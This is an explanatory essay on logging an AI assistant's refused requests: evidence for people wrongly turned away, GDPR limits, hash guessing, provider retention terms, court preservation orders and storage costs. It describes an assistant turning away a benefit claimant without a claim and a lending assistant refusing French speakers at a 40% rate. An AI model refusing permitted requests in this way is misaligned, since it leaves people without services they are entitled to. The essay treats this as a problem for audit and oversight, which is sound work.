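In substance, the woman's case looks strong. The assistant applied a rule to her circumstances and told her the result, and she left without a benefit. If an official had done the same at a counter, most people would say the official had made a decision.

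The agency's rules already account for the fact that a person can lose money before formally applying. Under certain conditions, the agency can date her application from an earlier inquiry or a written statement that she wants to claim. It can also backdate an application if its own misinformation caused the delay, but she needs evidence beyond her own word. The misinformation must also have come from an employee, and the rule doesn't specify whether an AI assistant counts as one.

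The claims system would have no evidence, because nobody opened a claim. A web server log could confirm that she visited on 3 March. A stored conversation would show what she asked and what the assistant told her, if the agency still had it and could connect it to her. If she used the assistant without logging in, the agency might have only a session number.

The agency could avoid much of this uncertainty by giving each person a dated reference number and a copy of their message before the model answers. They would then have evidence that didn't depend on the agency's retention policy.

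The agency could also remove the assistant's power to turn people away. The US food assistance programme, SNAP, requires offices to accept any application that has a name, an address and a signature, even if the applicant looks ineligible. Under a similar rule for the assistant, anyone who asked to claim would get a claim number, and anyone who didn't qualify would get a denial with reasons and a right to appeal. The agency would still need to log messages as they arrive, because if the assistant broke the rule, no claim would be recorded.

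## What does keeping refused requests cost?

Storing refused requests is cheap. The more serious problem is that the organisation then holds sensitive information about people it turned away. A court can demand that information, and keeping it may deter others from making requests. These are good reasons to keep less text and delete it sooner, but they don't justify keeping no record.

### Sensitive requests from people who got nothing

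Suppose a customer tells the lending assistant that her income fell during cancer treatment and asks it to leave those months off her application. The assistant declines and she leaves without a loan, but the bank now has a record of her illness. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, a 2025 survey of 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, found that 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive. Refused requests may be more sensitive than most, because people often explain their circumstances when they ask for an exception.

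Two principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply here. Data minimisation means personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what its purpose requires. Storage limitation means an organisation may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires. Neither principle prohibits a log of refusals, but the bank has to say what the log is for, and possible future usefulness isn't a sufficient purpose.

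To investigate complaints, the bank needs the customer's words and the assistant's reply, because a record with too little detail to settle a complaint is inadequate. It needs them only until the customer can no longer complain. To count refusals, the bank doesn't need the customer's words once it has labelled the reply. Keeping health details requires a further legal justification, such as explicit consent or the defence of legal claims.

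The log could harm her if the bank used it for another purpose. A label such as "false_statement" might lead the credit team to treat her as a fraud risk, even though she may not have known she had to include those months. The GDPR generally prohibits such reuse, but the bank should also deny the credit team access to the log.

Although the applicant got no loan in exchange for her data, she can use the record as evidence if the refusal was wrong, and the GDPR lets her ask for a copy.

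### Can a hash replace the text?

Kamimura's format for refusal records keeps only a hash of each prompt, partly so that the log doesn't become a collection of harmful content. That reason makes sense for an image generator that receives requests for abuse material, but it is less persuasive for a lending assistant.

As with hashed tool arguments, anyone with a copy of the log can guess prompts until one matches. Suppose there are 1,000 likely ways to ask the assistant to state a false income, and 100,000 plausible incomes in whole euros:

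1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million guesses

An ordinary computer can compute 10 million hashes a second, so it can test 100 million guesses in ten seconds. A long message with unusual details is much harder to guess, because every character has to match. Hashing therefore protects short, common requests the least.

Kamimura suggests access controls, limits on how fast people can query the log, and deletion after a set time. Query limits don't help once someone has copied the log. A keyed hash, which mixes a secret value into the calculation, would stop outsiders from testing guesses. The bank could still test them, though, and an auditor would need the key to check a prompt. A hash linked to a customer is still personal data, so it also needs a deletion date.

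Even if nobody can guess a request from its hash, the hash can't replace the text, because an auditor has to read the request to judge the refusal.

### What does a zero-retention agreement leave to the deployer?

The bank can reduce the number of copies by asking its model provider not to keep one. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes an equivalent arrangement, in which Anthropic doesn't store prompts or replies after returning the reply.

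These agreements cover the provider's copy, not the bank's chat database or gateway. They also have exceptions:

| Material | What happens despite a zero-retention agreement |
|---|---|
| Prompts to Anthropic's most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 | Kept for 30 days, unless Anthropic authorises an exception |
| Sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts | Kept until the customer deletes them |
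| Conversations that Anthropic's safety systems flag | Anthropic may keep them for up to two years |
| Use of OpenAI's agents endpoint | Logs kept for 30 days, and other data until the customer deletes it |
| Data sent to an outside MCP server | Depends on the server owner's policy |

The exception for flagged conversations matters most for refusals, because a request that triggers a provider's safety filter seems especially likely to be flagged. If a hospital laboratory deletes such a request after six months, Anthropic might still have a copy a year later.

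Where the agreement does apply, the deployer may have the only copy. OpenAI also makes these customers responsible for their users' compliance with its policies and for any legally required moderation and reporting.

A newer arrangement makes the deployer's own records even more important. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks for misuse across related requests. The text stays on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under keys the customer controls, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. A customer who wants to appeal has to investigate using its own records, which it can choose to share, so a bank that had deleted the text would have little evidence to support an appeal.

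### When a court wants the logs

A lawsuit can override a deletion policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023, and news organisations wanted users' conversations as evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang declined to order OpenAI to preserve all of its output logs. But her 13 May order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) required OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

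The district judge left the order in place in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought the court could infer that some users would delete conversations because they were infringing copyright. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most API customers, but not zero-retention customers, whose text OpenAI had never stored.

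OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) reports that the agreed terms excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI still had to keep other logs it had already set aside.

The court also ordered OpenAI to hand over conversations. OpenAI had proposed a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, then offered to search that sample and provide only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and the district judge agreed in January 2026. *When Chats Become Evidence* (National Law Review, 2026) says the court found that the sample's limited size, the removal of identifying details and a protective order gave users enough privacy. In March,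 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, which *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes as "recently discovered".

Deleting logs carries its own legal risk. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI, and Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused it of deleting conversation logs. In early November the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

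This is a US copyright case against a model provider, so it doesn't settle how a court would treat a bank's audit trail. But a customer who sues over discriminatory refusals would have a more direct need for the bank's refused conversations than the newspapers had for strangers' chats. The bank should expect a demand for those records, and its software should be able to pause deletion for particular customers or regions, as Maatman and colleagues recommend. Keeping no records would prevent the bank from disclosing customers' secrets, but would leave it unable to show that it had a lawful reason to refuse.

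### Do people ask less when they know about the log?

Some of the best-known evidence dates from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney found that traffic to sensitive Wikipedia articles dropped immediately and that the longer-term trend also changed. Common Dreams (2016) reports a 20% drop for articles on terrorism. Tucker reports in Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* that US Google searches for terms likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 5%. People in the ten largest US trading partners also searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "eating disorder".

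These studies compare behaviour before and after the news, so other events may explain part of the change. People may also fear a security agency more than a bank. Still, the result for "eating disorder" suggests that people who feel watched may avoid private questions unrelated to the government.

*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) reports an experiment closer to an assistant's situation. Participants talked on two days to a chatbot that introduced itself either as a stranger who would forget them or as a companion who would remember. People with the forgetful chatbot felt more comfortable opening up when the first conversation was about loneliness, but comfort did not differ significantly when it was about hobbies. The two chatbots differed in personality as well as memory, so the experiment doesn't isolate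 the effect of keeping a record.

The researchers logged every message, including those sent to the chatbot that promised to forget, though they didn't read them. A bank that made the same promise while keeping an audit trail would mislead its customers.

Other evidence suggests that many people don't change their behaviour. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), most participants said they did nothing to protect their privacy during empathetic conversations with chatbots, although a few avoided voice chats. Being identifiable may matter more than being logged. Participants in *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)* were generally willing to discuss sensitive health topics anonymously, but many were uneasy about giving a name or phone number. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* reports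 that some earlier studies found people disclose more to medical chatbots because they fear less judgement, while others suggest that distrust outweighs this effect in healthcare.

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether logging deters staff from asking about misconduct at work. A nurse who suspects a colleague of falsifying drug records might well avoid asking an assistant about it if her manager can read the logs. The hospital could reduce this risk by denying managers access to the logs and making clear to staff who can read them.

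Deterrence also makes refusal counts harder to interpret. If refusals fall from 60 a month to 45 after the bank announces its log, the announcement may have discouraged fraud, or it may have discouraged honest customers from asking awkward questions. The log can't show which, because it doesn't include requests that were never made.

### How much storage does it take?

Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 requests a day and refuses 6% of them, as in the mixed month. Each request produces four 500-byte log entries, for its arrival, two tool calls and its outcome. The entries total 2 kilobytes (KB) of metadata, with fields similar to Solace's. The messages, replies, tool arguments and tool results add 18 KB.

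A gateway that saves every prompt in full needs much more storage, because the runtime resends the whole conversation with each call to the model. A request that makes four calls of 30 KB each takes up 120 KB.

| What the bank keeps | Calculation for one day | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 10,000 × 2 KB | 20 MB | 7.3 GB |
| Metadata for all, text for refusals | 10,000 × 2 KB + 600 × 18 KB | 30.8 MB | 11.2 GB |
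| Metadata and text for all | 10,000 × 20 KB | 200 MB | 73 GB |
| Every prompt in full | 10,000 × 120 KB | 1.2 GB | 438 GB |

These sizes are assumptions, but even large errors wouldn't make storage expensive. At an assumed price of $0.03 per gigabyte per month, keeping 438 GB for a year costs about $158. Backups and search software would cost extra, and 1,000 scanned payslips a day at 1 MB each would add 365 GB a year. The much larger bills that brokerages reported to SIFMA cover all their communications, so they are a poor guide to the cost of an agent's log.

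Reading the log costs far more than storing it. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each refusal, reading all 600 of the bank's daily refusals takes 20 hours, while reading a random sample of 30 takes one hour.

### Keeping less than everything

The bank has options between keeping all text for years and keeping none. The table compares some of them by the audit questions the bank could still answer with each.

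| Approach | How often does the assistant refuse each group? | What happened to this customer? | Was the refusal right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata for all, text for refusals and a random sample | Yes | Yes, if the bank recognised the refusal | Yes, where the text survives |
| Encrypted text, opened under an agreed procedure | Yes, from the metadata | Yes, after approval | Yes, after approval |
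| Text for 30 days, metadata for two years | Yes | In full for 30 days, then only the outcome | Only for 30 days |
| Refusal counts only | Yes, for groups the bank chose in advance | No | No |

The first three approaches can compare groups only if the metadata includes the relevant characteristic, such as language.

Keeping the text of only some requests depends on labeling them correctly. If the software mistakes a refusal for an answer, the bank deletes the text that would have revealed the mistake. The random sample lets the bank estimate how often this happens, but it probably won't include the conversation of a customer who complains.

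**Encrypted text.** Anthropic's 30-day retention requirement for its most capable models is an example of controlled access. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no staff can read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. The bank could go further and require both its privacy officer and an outside auditor to approve each opening.

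If each customer's text is encrypted with its own key, the bank can also delete the text by destroying the key. A hash chain computed over the encrypted text would remain intact, so the bank could erase the text without losing tamper evidence. Encryption doesn't protect the text from a court order, though, because a court can order whoever has the key to decrypt it.

The bank should decide how long to keep each type of record based on what it needs the record for. Thirty days may be enough to label replies and fix faults, but a customer may take months to learn that a refusal was wrong. Kamimura suggests keeping refusal events for at least two years in regulated settings. Those events contain hashes rather than the original text, so the suggestion doesn't justify keeping everyone's words for as long.

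**Counts only.** *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analysed conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot while limiting their exposure. Automatic classifiers processed the conversations, and the researchers analysed only the classifiers' outputs and other metrics. They reported only figures that covered more than 200 users. The same threshold would hide the bank's discrimination problem. The bank couldn't report the 40% refusal rate for French speakers in the uneven month, because their 200 requests came from at most 200 people. The bank also couldn't correct its counts if it later found that its labelling method had missed refusals in French.

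A combination would work better than any one of these. The bank could encrypt all text and keep it for 30 days. After that, it could keep only the text of requests without a tool call and a random 2% of the rest, then delete that text and all metadata after two years. If 10% of requests involve no tool call, this takes about 35 GB in total. The bank would keep every refusal the assistant made without using a tool, even if the software failed to label it. It would also keep some harmless questions about interest rates, and it would still lose most unlabeled partial refusals.
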